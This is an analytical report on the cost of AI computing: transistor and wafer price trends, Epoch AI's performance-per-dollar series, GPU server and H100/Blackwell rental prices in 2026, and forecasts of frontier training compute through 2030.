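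The better objection comes from Greg Yeric of ARM Research, who pointed out in a conference talk, which Cadence summarised, that all the charts showing rising transistor costs came from a single report, and that the report relied on a model. Manufacturers publish little about their costs. In another model, which SemiWiki described, costs stopped falling between 20 and 16 nm, when makers adopted a new transistor shape without shrinking anything, and then fell again at the historical rate.

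Wafer prices suggest that the silicon for each transistor became at least 14 percent cheaper between Nvidia's GK110, a large 28 nm chip, and its H100, made on a 5 nm-class process. The GK110 had 7.1 billion transistors on 561 square millimetres. The H100 has 80 billion on 814, nearly eight times the density. TechSpot's *TSMC could charge over $30,000* puts a 28 nm wafer at roughly $3,000 in 2014, and TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) puts a 3 nm wafer at around $20,000 in late 2025. If a 5 nm wafer costs less than a 3 nm one, its price is less than 6.7 times that of the 28 nm wafer, so density rose more than price. The estimate assumes similar yields, and the saving is somewhat larger after inflation.

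The 2014 claim was slightly too strong. The two chips are ten years apart, and at the old rate of 20 percent a year, the cost would have fallen by 89 percent.

For the newest nodes, the answer depends on which 3 nm price is the starting point. TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025) relays a Taiwanese report that a 2 nm wafer was expected to cost up to $30,000 and a 1.4 nm wafer up to $45,000. TrendForce relayed a report that 2 nm would cost only 10 to 20 percent more than 3 nm. Fudzilla's *TSMC price hikes not as brutal as feared, but still grim* (2025) reconciles the two figures by reporting that a 2 nm wafer would still cost about $30,000, but that TSMC was raising the prices of its two main 3 nm versions, N3E and N3P, to about $25,000 and $27,000. The table combines these prices with density gains of 15 percent from 3 to 2 nm, from TechSpot,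 and 20 percent from 2 to 1.4 nm, from Engadget's *TSMC shows off 1.4nm chip tech that will appear in future iPhones* (2025).

| Step | Wafer price | Density | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm at $20,000 to 2 nm at $30,000 | +50% | +15% | +30% |
| N3E at $25,000 to 2 nm at $30,000 | +20% | +15% | +4% |
| N3P at $27,000 to 2 nm at $30,000 | +11% | +15% | −3% |
| 2 nm at $30,000 to 1.4 nm at $45,000 | +50% | +20% | +25% |

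The two middle rows look reassuring only because the older process also became more expensive. All these prices come from press reports, since TSMC doesn't comment on pricing. Large customers may pay less.

However, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that capacity for a given number of wafers costs substantially more to build at 2 nm than at 3 nm, and will cost more again at 1.4 nm. Intel's finance chief, in remarks reported in Tom's Hardware's *Intel CFO confirms that 14A will be more expensive*, said that the company's next process, 14A, does not need significantly more investment than its predecessor, 18A, but that each wafer will cost more. TSMC's gross margin also rose, from 56.1 percent of revenue in 2024 to 59.9 percent in 2025, so higher costs are not the whole explanation.

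Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that the manufacturing cost of a billion transistors on a large AI chip rises from about $5.40 at 5 nm to about $11 at A16, TSMC's version of 2 nm for data centres. A rise is believable, but its size is doubtful. By Bajarin's figures, capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost $16 billion at 5 nm and costs $28 to $30 billion at 2 nm and A16. An interviewer in Tom's Hardware gave density gains of 30 percent from 5 to 3 nm, 15 percent from 3 to 2 nm, and 7 to 10 percent from 2 nm to A16. Together, the capacity costs and density gains imply 6 to 17 percent more capital spending per transistor. The rest of the doubling would have to come from worse yields, other costs or the assumptions in Bajarin's model, and his consultancy sells the details of the model only to subscribers.

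Density gains also depend on what is on the chip. According to Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC*, TSMC made its logic circuits 1.6 to 1.7 times as dense between 5 and 3 nm, but the cells of its on-chip memory, called SRAM, shrank by 5 percent in one version of the 3 nm process and not at all in the other. AI chips use a lot of this memory. A company moving a design that was mostly SRAM to 3 nm would have paid more per wafer for almost no gain in density.

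Chen finds in *Declining density scaling trend for TSMC nodes* that TSMC has fallen short of the traditional standard, a doubling of density per node, since the step from 7 to 5 nm. Zhang told Tom's Hardware that density still grows by about 20 percent per generation and called this consistent with the past, but it is consistent only with the recent past. TSMC began volume production at 2 nm in late 2025 and plans 1.4 nm for 2028. At that pace, with 20 percent growth per generation, density would take about a decade to double.

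Chipmaking prices may rise even when the manufacturing process has not changed. The Standard's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027* reports planned increases that include the old 28 nm process. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) cites a TrendForce forecast that prices will rise 5 to 20 percent across the industry in 2027. A reasonable forecast is that transistors will not get cheaper in the next year or two.

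### The research effort behind Moore's law

It took more and more people to keep chip density doubling. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. For chips, they assumed a constant growth rate of 35 percent a year in natural logs, which is a doubling every two years. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of chipmakers and equipment makers by the wage of highly skilled workers.

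By this measure, the research effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7 percent a year. The pace of Moore's law stayed the same, so each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much to it in 2014 as in 1971. The industry had to double its research effort every ten years to keep that pace.

The figure of 18 is approximate. Research budgets also pay for product design, so the effort devoted to density alone may have grown more slowly. Assuming that density grew at a constant rate causes an error in the other direction. DonanımHaber's *Yarı iletkenlerde yeni yol haritası*, a Turkish report on an industry roadmap, describes density growth of about 50 percent a year from 1998 to 2010 and much slower growth since. If density grew by less than 35 percent a year towards the end of the period, productivity fell further than the economists calculated.

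The industry could afford the increase because its sales grew too, so this cause of cheaper computing depends on demand as well as physics. Factories cost even more than research. In the five years to 2025, TSMC spent $30 billion on research and $167 billion on plant and equipment. It budgeted $52 to $56 billion for capital spending in 2026.

### Energy per operation and physical limits

Better energy efficiency makes computing cheaper by reducing both the electricity each computation uses and the heat that limits how fast a chip can run. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Jonathan Koomey and colleagues, 2011) compared machines from 1946 to 2009 and found that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years, or about 80-fold per decade. This trend began with valve computers, long before Dennard's rules applied. Koomey later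 found that after 2000 the doubling time for computers at full load lengthened to a little over two and a half years, which is a gain of roughly 14-fold per decade.

Manufacturing now provides only part of that. Under Dennard scaling, each generation cut the energy needed to switch a transistor by 64 percent. The chip industry's roadmap, IRDS (2016), projected a cut of about 36 percent per node, and Zhang gives about 30 percent for TSMC's recent generations. With a new generation every two and a half to three years, a 30 percent cut in power doubles efficiency every five to six years. Any faster improvement has to come from design, including the shorter numbers and specialised circuits that designers can exploit only once.

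Zhang also told Tom's Hardware that electricity is now the largest single cost of a data centre, which is hard to believe for AI chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so running it all year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $610 before cooling, while the chip itself cost $26,000 in 2025. Power matters more as a limit on how many chips a site can run.

The minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit, known as Landauer's limit, is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Real chips cannot get close to it, because a multiplication involves many bits and most of the energy goes into charging wires and switching transistors reliably. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) allows for these losses. It estimates that CMOS, the type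 of circuit in nearly all of today's chips, can reach at most 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time.

A factor of 200 is 7.6 doublings, which would take about twenty years at Koomey's later rate and about forty at the rate manufacturing alone now provides. The estimate of 200 is uncertain, but a tenfold error would add or remove only 3.3 doublings, so this limit is no reason to expect progress to stop by 2030.

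Geometry may become a problem sooner. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) reports the plans of imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the main chipmakers. DonanımHaber dates the 0.3 nm node to 2040 instead. Chipmakers would begin stacking the two types of transistor in a CMOS circuit on top of each other at the node called 0.7 nm, due in 2034. The finest wires would still be 12 to 16 nm apart, down from 24 to 26 nm at the start of the roadmap. Closer wires alone would raise density about 3.2-fold, and the rest of a possible 10- to 12-fold gain depends on stacking and redesign. If the full gain arrived by 2040, density would double about every four years.

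Wires also limit speed. The 2016 roadmap projected that circuits would get 22 percent faster per node if one ignored the wiring, but only 9 percent faster with the most tightly packed wires. A stacked transistor also takes more manufacturing steps than a flat one, so making chips denser doesn't necessarily make transistors cheaper. Transistors get cheaper only if the price of a wafer rises more slowly than the number of transistors on it, and at 2 nm the price rises only slightly more slowly.

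## Measuring the price of AI computing today

Transistors made with the newest manufacturing processes have almost stopped getting cheaper, but a dollar spent on AI chips in late 2025 bought about two and a half times as much computing as in early 2023. Epoch AI estimates that computing per dollar grows by 49 percent a year. But in 2026 the hourly rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose by a third or more. Anyone estimating the cost of AI computing must therefore choose between purchase prices and rents.

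### Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 to 2025

For each quarter, Epoch AI added up the computing power of the AI chips sold and divided it by the money spent on them:

Performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

The calculations cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Performance is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or twice as many on 8-bit numbers, scores 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations a second either way. This adjustment removes most of the apparent gain from switching to shorter numbers. Some remains because multiplier circuits shrink more than in proportion to the length of the numbers, so halving the length may more than double the speed. Any speedup beyond double still counts as progress.

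For each chip, Epoch AI publishes the performance per dollar, relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000, and the spending in constant late-2025 dollars. Multiplying the two figures for each chip and adding up the products gives the average for the quarter. The table shows this calculation for the last quarter of 2025. The GB200 and GB300 are Nvidia Blackwell chips, Trainium2 is Amazon's and the TPU v6e is Google's.

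| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Spending (billion dollars) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.6 |
| GB200 | 1.76 | 15.51 | 27.3 |
| GB300 | 2.33 | 32.03 | 74.6 |
| Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.34 | 5.9 |
| TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.63 | 9.6 |
| Other | 2.42 | 9.00 | 21.8 |
| Total | | 60.12 | 139.8 |

The average is 139.8/60.12, or 2.32 times the performance per dollar of an H100. Epoch AI rates the TPU v6e at 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, so one unit in the table is 6.1 × 10¹¹ and the average is 1.4 × 10¹². The same calculation for the first quarter of 2023 gives 0.92 units, or 5.6 × 10¹¹.

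### Growth in steps

Repeating the calculation for all twelve quarters shows that the growth was far from steady.

| Year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 2024 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| 2025 | 1.60 | 1.96 | 2.27 | 2.32 |

Epoch AI estimates that average computing performance per dollar grew about 6 percent a year until mid-2024 and roughly doubled each year after that. Growth sped up as buyers moved to Blackwell chips, which rose from 20 percent of spending in late 2024 to 79 percent a year later. The H100's performance per constant dollar improved by only about 8 percent a year, through price cuts and inflation. Once most spending had shifted to Blackwell, the average had little further to rise, and it grew by only 2.5 percent in the last quarter of 2025.

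Some of the rise came from the end of sales of the H20, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia made for China, which offered a third of the H100's performance per dollar. The H20 accounted for a tenth of spending in late 2024 and none by the end of 2025. Excluding the H20, the average would have risen by 66 percent over that year instead of 81 percent.

From the first quarter to the last, the average rose by a factor of 2.54 in two and three-quarter years, or 40 percent a year. The 49 percent figure comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all twelve values. That line rises threefold, from 0.71 to 2.14. It starts lower than the average in any quarter because a single line was fitted to both a flat stretch and a steep one. The 40 percent figure is the right measure of how much more a dollar bought at the end than at the start.

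Epoch AI calculated a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent by bootstrap resampling, which refits the line to random redraws of the data. This interval accounts for scatter around the line, but not for where in a product cycle the series starts and stops. Fitting the same line to the first eight quarters gives 19 percent a year, well outside the interval. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still gave 49 percent, but the underlying series excludes the price changes of 2026 because it stops in December 2025, after which sales estimates are incomplete.

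### Why earlier estimates were lower

Earlier Epoch AI estimates of the growth in performance per dollar were about 30 and 37 percent a year. They differ from the new estimate in several ways unrelated to how fast chips improved.

One difference is that the older figures came from trends across chip models, so a chip that hardly anyone bought could count as much as a bestseller. From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, a plain average of computing per dollar across the five chips that Epoch AI lists by name in each quarter rose by 19 percent, while the average weighted by spending rose by 81 percent. Amazon's and Google's chips were already good value in 2024 and changed little, but most buyers moved from the H100 to Blackwell.

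The number format also matters. Our World in Data's 32-bit series, drawn from Epoch AI's older dataset, covers GPUs used to train large models or designed for machine learning. It leaves out the gains from shorter numbers, which measuring performance in bit-operations includes. By Epoch AI's figures, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast, so it offers about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over nine years, that is also a gain of 49 percent a year. The match is partly luck, because the P100 came just before Nvidia added special circuits for neural networks, and a comparison starting with a chip from a year later would have missed that jump.

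The periods differ too. An analyst working in 2024 had no Blackwell sales to include, and would have seen slow growth since 2023.

| Estimate | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the new interval | 66% | 1.4 | 12.6-fold |
| New estimate, fitted line | 49% | 1.7 | 7.3-fold |
| New data, first and last quarters | 40% | 2.1 | 5.4-fold |
| Earlier estimate | 37% | 2.2 | 4.8-fold |
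| Bottom of the new interval | 36% | 2.3 | 4.7-fold |
| Earlier estimate | 30% | 2.6 | 3.7-fold |

The old and new figures are closer than they look, because 37 percent lies just inside the new interval. But the new estimate implies twice as much computing per dollar after five years as the lowest earlier estimate does. For projecting what a chip budget will buy, about 40 percent seems safer than 49, because the fitted rate depends so heavily on a single change of chip generation.

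### Peak speeds, bare chips and sellers' margins

Epoch AI takes peak speeds from specification sheets, but real programs run slower. If developers reach the same share of peak speed on old and new chips, this overstates performance per dollar but not its growth. If they reach a smaller share on new chips, true growth is below 49 percent. Developers who can't work with very short numbers also get less from a chip whose highest listed speed depends on them.

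The prices are approximate. Epoch AI uses one price per chip, except for the H100 and H200, which it treats as a single product whose price falls each year. The estimate therefore misses discounts and later price changes for the other chips, and prices of chips sold in restricted markets are especially uncertain. Epoch AI leaves out a few makers, including Cerebras, Groq and Microsoft. It counts chips when their makers sell them, which may be some time before they are running.

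Comparisons between sellers are the least reliable part. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners. For Nvidia it counts the price to customers. The Business Times' *Nvidia customers face AI server price hikes of more than 15%*, a Bloomberg story from August 2026, gives Nvidia's gross margin as 75 percent of sales, so its customers pay about four times the cost of production. At production cost, a GB300 would score about 9.3 in the table above, compared with 5.88 for the TPU v6e. This calculation is rough, because the margin covers the whole company and Google's cost includes its partners' profits. But it shows that Google's apparent lead of 2.5 to 1 over the GB300 is not evidence of a better chip, though the lead is a real advantage to Google, which can buy at that price.

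Changes in profit margins can also distort the trend. If Nvidia cut its margin from 75 to 50 percent, its prices would halve and performance per dollar would double without any change in the chips. Treating Google and Amazon differently has little effect on the average because they account for little of the spending. Leaving out the TPU v6e and Trainium2 lowers the figure for late 2025 from 2.32 to 2.18.

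### The rising price of servers

An AI chip has to run in a server, which also contains ordinary processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* introduces an index of asking prices for complete servers with eight Nvidia chips. A new H100 server costs $324,438, or $40,555 per chip, while a bare board with eight H100s costs $179,000, or $22,375 per chip. The board's price is only 55 percent of the server's. These are advertised prices, and for each type of server the highest is about 1.7 times the lowest.

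Leaving out the server would not affect the growth rate if its share of the cost stayed the same, but the memory shortage made servers more expensive. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), server makers began raising prices in January 2026 by much more than their component costs had risen. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that follows the chip industry and also helps AI companies find GPUs to rent. TechRadar's *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly hiking prices* cites a Financial Times report from November that GPU servers had risen in price by at least 20 to 30 percent. Servers with only ordinary processors had at least tripled in price, because memory makes up a larger part of their cost.

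If a server becomes 25 percent more expensive and its chips stay the same, a dollar buys 20 percent less computing. That cancels nearly seven months of progress at 49 percent a year. Some buyers had already signed contracts when suppliers asked for up to 45 percent more before delivery. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI server buyers face surprise price hikes after signing contracts* describes a case that reached an Irish court. The trading firm XTX says it had agreed a price of about $549 million with Dell, which later asked for another $62 million to $70 million. Dell contests the claims. Bloomberg reported that many servers with Nvidia chips would cost over 15 percent more from early 2027. Epoch AI's series may therefore overstate buyers' gains in the next few years, even if chip prices stay flat.

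### What an hour costs

Renting avoids the question of what a server contains, because the hourly price normally covers the whole machine, its electricity and its building. But the going rate is hard to determine. Most rentals are private contracts for six months or longer. Companies that post hourly rates for immediate use, called on-demand rates, seldom change them, so they run out of chips when demand is high.

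SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 market participants each month. In its data, the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract fell from $2.70–3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 to $1.45–1.95 in October 2025. AI companies' demand then grew so fast that the price had risen to $2.00–2.70 by March 2026, when on-demand H100s had sold out. Most people in the industry had expected the price to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived.

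A different index from the same firm did not show this. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, that index combines posted and contract prices and gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies. It stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 from July 2025 to March 2026. The largest clouds charged more to begin with and changed their rates less. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, the head of the price-data firm Silicon Data said on-demand rates at smaller GPU rental companies, known as neoclouds, had risen 15 to 20 percent since January, while those at the largest clouds had been fairly stable.

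Silicon Data's own index rose further in the following months. UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) puts the index at just under $2 an hour for the H100 in early 2026 and nearly $3 by August. Silicon Data draws on about 100 sources and says it adjusts for location, cluster size and how the chips are connected (Silicon Data, 2025). Its competitor Ornn uses only completed transactions (Chowdhry, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, 2026). Ornn also arranges short-term rentals.

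Ornn's figures moved more sharply. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* cites a 63 percent rise in the H100's rental price within a month in the spring of 2026. By autumn, Ornn data in Asianet Newsable showed the H100 up only 35 percent since January, compared with 120 percent for Blackwell's B200 and 160 percent for the H200. If both H100 figures are right, the price must have been below its January level before the jump or fallen afterwards. An index of completed short-term deals probably exaggerates such swings, so a single month's figure is a poor basis for a budget.

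By mid-October, measures of H100 rental prices differed widely. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of completed rentals from neoclouds, at $2.74 an hour, with the median of 36 advertised rates, at $3.53. The two samples cover different companies and days, so the 29 percent difference doesn't measure the discount that customers negotiate. Nebius, one of the more expensive sellers, raised its H100 rate from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

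| Date | Measure | Dollars per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | One-year contracts | 2.70–3.40 |
| October 2025 | One-year contracts | 1.45–1.95 |
| April 2026 | One-year contracts | 2.10–2.70 |
| August 2026 | On-demand index | nearly 3 |
| October 2026 | Nebius's posted rate | 4.50 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Median advertised rate | 3.53 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Completed neocloud rentals | 2.74 |
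| Late November 2026 | Implied market price | 2.95 |

The choice of price matters even for a small job. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at its peak, so 10²¹ operations take at least 278 hours. That costs $761 at the October transaction price and $981 at the advertised price. A program that reaches 40 percent of peak speed costs two and a half times as much at either price.

The November price comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which does not name the index behind it. It also gives $6.88 for the H200, $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, so Epoch AI's method treats the two as equal, although the H200 rents for more than twice as much. At Nebius the H200 costs only 20 percent more. A thin market may explain part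 of the wider gap, but renters clearly pay for more than peak speed.

Blackwell rents had started to fall by then. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, citing The Information, reports that Ornn's on-demand B200 rate fell 8.8 percent between 8 and 24 November, followed by a slight recovery in the wider market. That recovery is consistent with the 4.7 percent weekly rise reported by EconoTimes. One executive described declines of 30 to 40 percent for some multi-year contracts. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX, which rents out part of its AI data centres, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from $15 or more to $10–12.

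SemiAnalysis estimated that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10 percent in November. In IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising significantly for large, well-connected ones. Musk rents out chips and was looking for more to rent, so he knows the market but has a stake in it. His distinction is plausible, because training a large model requires thousands of chips in constant communication, which a collection of small clusters can't provide.

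### How both trends can be true

Epoch AI's series compares different chips in successive years, while a rental series usually follows one chip. When buyers move from the H100 to the GB300, performance per dollar at purchase rises, regardless of how the hourly rental price of installed H100s changes.

Better new chips normally push down the rents of old ones, because customers who can get a newer chip won't pay more for an hour on an H100 than the same work costs on the newer one. In line with this, one-year H100 rents fell by about 44 percent between early 2023 and October 2025. In 2026, however, the newer Blackwell chips were scarce too, and their rents rose along with those of the older chips.

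A rough calculation suggests that the rents of old and new chips were still linked in late 2026. A B300 server costs about 1.7 times as much as an H100 server, and the similar GB300 offers 2.3 times the performance per dollar, so a B300 should be nearly four times as fast at its peak. At $10.85 an hour, it provides the computing power of one H100 for about $2.80, close to the H100's actual rent of $2.95, and a renter who chooses it gets 6 percent more computing per dollar. At Nebius's posted rates, where a B300 costs only 2.1 times as much as an H100, the renter gets 85 percent more. A buyer gets 130 percent more.

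The rest of the gain goes to whoever owns the chips. Rented out every hour of the year at $10.85 an hour, a B300 would earn back its $68,035 share of the server's price in less than nine months. An H100 in a new server would take 19 months at $2.95 an hour, and would have taken 33 months at the October 2025 rate of $1.70. These figures exclude electricity, buildings, networks and idle hours, so the true payback times are longer. For China, SMM's market report *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* lists an H100 server for sale at 3.4 million yuan and a top monthly rent of 85,000 yuan, which implies a payback time of 40 months, though the sale price comes from a single quote.

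Such high earnings lead companies to buy more chips, which eventually brings rents down. The earnings also keep old machines valuable. Refurbished H100 servers sell for 76 percent of the price of new ones, a much smaller loss than the rapid improvement in new chips would normally cause. An owner in 2026 who assumed that a chip loses half its value every year would have greatly overstated the cost of computing.

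The right measure depends on the decision it has to support:

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How much computing will a budget for new chips buy? | Performance per dollar of chips sold, weighted by spending |
| What will a new data centre's machines cost? | Delivered price of complete servers |
| Is chip technology improving? | Performance per dollar at a fixed number format, with margins held constant |
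| What will a training run on rented chips cost? | Contract rent for that chip, cluster size and period |
| What is an existing chip worth? | Its current rent and its resale price |

There is not yet a public market for next year's GPU rents. Two large exchange companies, CME and ICE, plan to offer futures contracts on GPU rents, based on Silicon Data's and Ornn's indexes, but Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that regulators had not approved the contracts and that CME had missed its target date of 5 October.

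Applying a growth rate from purchases to rents can lead to a large error. In October 2025, an H100 rented for $1.70 an hour on a one-year contract. If computing per dollar grew by 49 percent a year, the same computing would cost $1.14 an hour in October 2026. Completed rentals that month averaged $2.74, 2.4 times as much, and differences in contract length probably explain at most part of the gap.

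## Forecasting how much computing AI developers will have

The difference between buying chips and renting them also matters in forecasts of training compute, the number of operations used to train an AI model. Since 2020 the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, much faster than chips have become cheaper. Most of that growth came from developers spending more, so a forecast of chip prices alone is a poor guide to how much computing they will have.

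### The equation for buyers and for renters

A developer that buys its machines can calculate:

Training compute = purchase cost × FLOP/s per dollar × running time × utilisation

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, estimates that a system of 100,000 H100s costs $4 billion to $5 billion with its buildings and networks, or about $45,000 per chip. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second (FLOP/s), so a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and $4.5 billion buys 10²⁰. If the training program achieves 40 percent of peak speed (its utilisation), a run of three and a half months (9.2 million seconds) performs 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations.

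A developer that rents pays for speed and time together:

Training compute = rent paid × peak operations per dollar × utilisation

The same run takes 256 million chip-hours. Renting them at $2.74 an hour, the price of completed H100 rentals in October 2026, costs $700 million, less than a sixth of the purchase cost. Chip-hours already include running time, so the calculation has no separate term for it. A longer run costs more rent, whereas an owner pays little more than the electricity to extend a run and still has the machines afterwards.

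### Where the growth came from

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing 5 times a year and training cost 3.5 times. Poleg charts Epoch AI's cost estimates in *The price of the frontier* and explains that they spread the cost of hardware and energy over the training run, so they work like rent. The ratio of the two growth rates, about 1.4 a year, is the combined gain from price-performance and utilisation. On a logarithmic scale, spending contributed 78 percent of the growth in compute (ln 3.5 / ln 5).

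The remainder of 1.4 is too imprecise to measure chip progress. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the growth in compute is 4 to 6, which alone would put the remainder between 1.1 and 1.7. The remainder also includes gains in utilisation, which Epoch AI found rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year among the 22 models with utilisation data. Dividing that out leaves 1.3 for price-performance, less than the 1.49 that Epoch AI measured from 2023 to 2025.

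According to Epoch AI, the purchase cost of leading AI supercomputers doubled every 13 months, and their performance doubled every nine months. Epoch AI also found that training runs became 1.4 times as long each year.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost | 1.90 | 47% |
| Price-performance | 1.33 | 21% |
| Running time | 1.40 | 25% |
| Utilisation | 1.10 | 7% |
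| All four multiplied | 3.9 | 100% |

The product is just below Epoch AI's interval, which is reasonable agreement for trends that cover different machines and years. Spending is the largest factor in both versions, but in the renter's version it also includes the cost of longer runs.

Developers can't keep lengthening training runs for much longer. A developer that trains for too long finishes with outdated chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that the longest sensible run is about nine months, which the trend would reach around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, the product in the table would drop from 3.9 to 2.8 a year unless developers bought more chips to compensate.

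The cost of the most expensive training runs may already be growing more slowly than its long-run average rate. According to Poleg, the cost of the most expensive known run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, or roughly 2.2 times a year. Alternatively, developers may have trained more expensive models without publishing enough information to estimate their cost.

### A forecast from 2026 to 2030

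The next table multiplies four years of price-performance growth by four years of spending growth, assuming constant utilisation. Spending means rent, or the share of a machine's cost that falls within the run. The slowest price-performance growth rate is Coyle and Hampton's figure for GPUs after 2015, the middle one is an earlier Epoch AI estimate, and the fastest is Epoch AI's current estimate.

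| Price-performance growth per year | Spending flat | Spending doubles yearly | Spending grows 3.5 times yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 2.1 | 33 | 310 |
| 1.37 | 3.5 | 56 | 530 |
| 1.49 | 4.9 | 79 | 740 |

Assuming the fastest rate of hardware improvement instead of the slowest multiplies the forecast amount of computing by 2.4, while assuming that spending follows its recent trend instead of staying flat multiplies it by 150. A forecaster with limited time should therefore use most of it to forecast the budget, unless there is good reason to think that the budget will stay flat.

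Turning these factors into operations requires a starting point, and public data for 2026 are poor. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A year of growth at the usual pace would bring that to 2.5 × 10²⁷ by mid-2026. From there, the middle row gives 9 × 10²⁷ operations in 2030 if spending stays flat, 1.4 × 10²⁹ if it doubles every year and 1.3 × 10³⁰ if it follows the recent trend.

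A run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations would cost $4.8 billion at 40 percent utilisation and a rental price of $2.74 per H100-hour. If spending doubled every year, a run would cost $76 billion by 2030. If spending grew 3.5 times a year, it would cost more than $700 billion, or $75 billion if the starting cost were $500 million, in line with the known runs on Poleg's chart. The recent trend is therefore conceivable until 2030 only if today's largest runs cost much less than the estimate based on rental prices.

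### Chips, memory, power and money

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next chips arrive.

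Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 makers had sold AI chips equivalent to 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running. A training run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations would occupy about 680,000 of those, or 4 percent, for three and a half months. If supply grows 2.5 times a year, it will be 39 times as large after four years. In the middle row of the forecast, the run's share would rise to about 6 percent if spending doubled each year, and to 58 percent if spending grew 3.5 times a year.

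Growth in the supply of AI chips requires very large spending. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown about 70 percent a year, while the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 49 percent a year. Together these account for the 2.5-fold yearly growth in chip sales (1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5). Epoch AI expects total AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Four more years of 70 percent growth would bring it to about $8 trillion.

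For a few years, the leading developers can grow faster than the industry by taking computing power from other users. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total tripled each year. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working total. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with 20 percent and keep growing at OpenAI's pace relative to the world's total would have 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total.

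In 2025, AI chip makers had enough processor chips but were short of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, according to another edition of Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory has since reached 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024. The DRAM shortage therefore raises the price of AI chips and limits how many makers can finish.

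Power and buildings take longer to add than chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's electricity use at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so forecasters can already check which sites are under construction for 2028.

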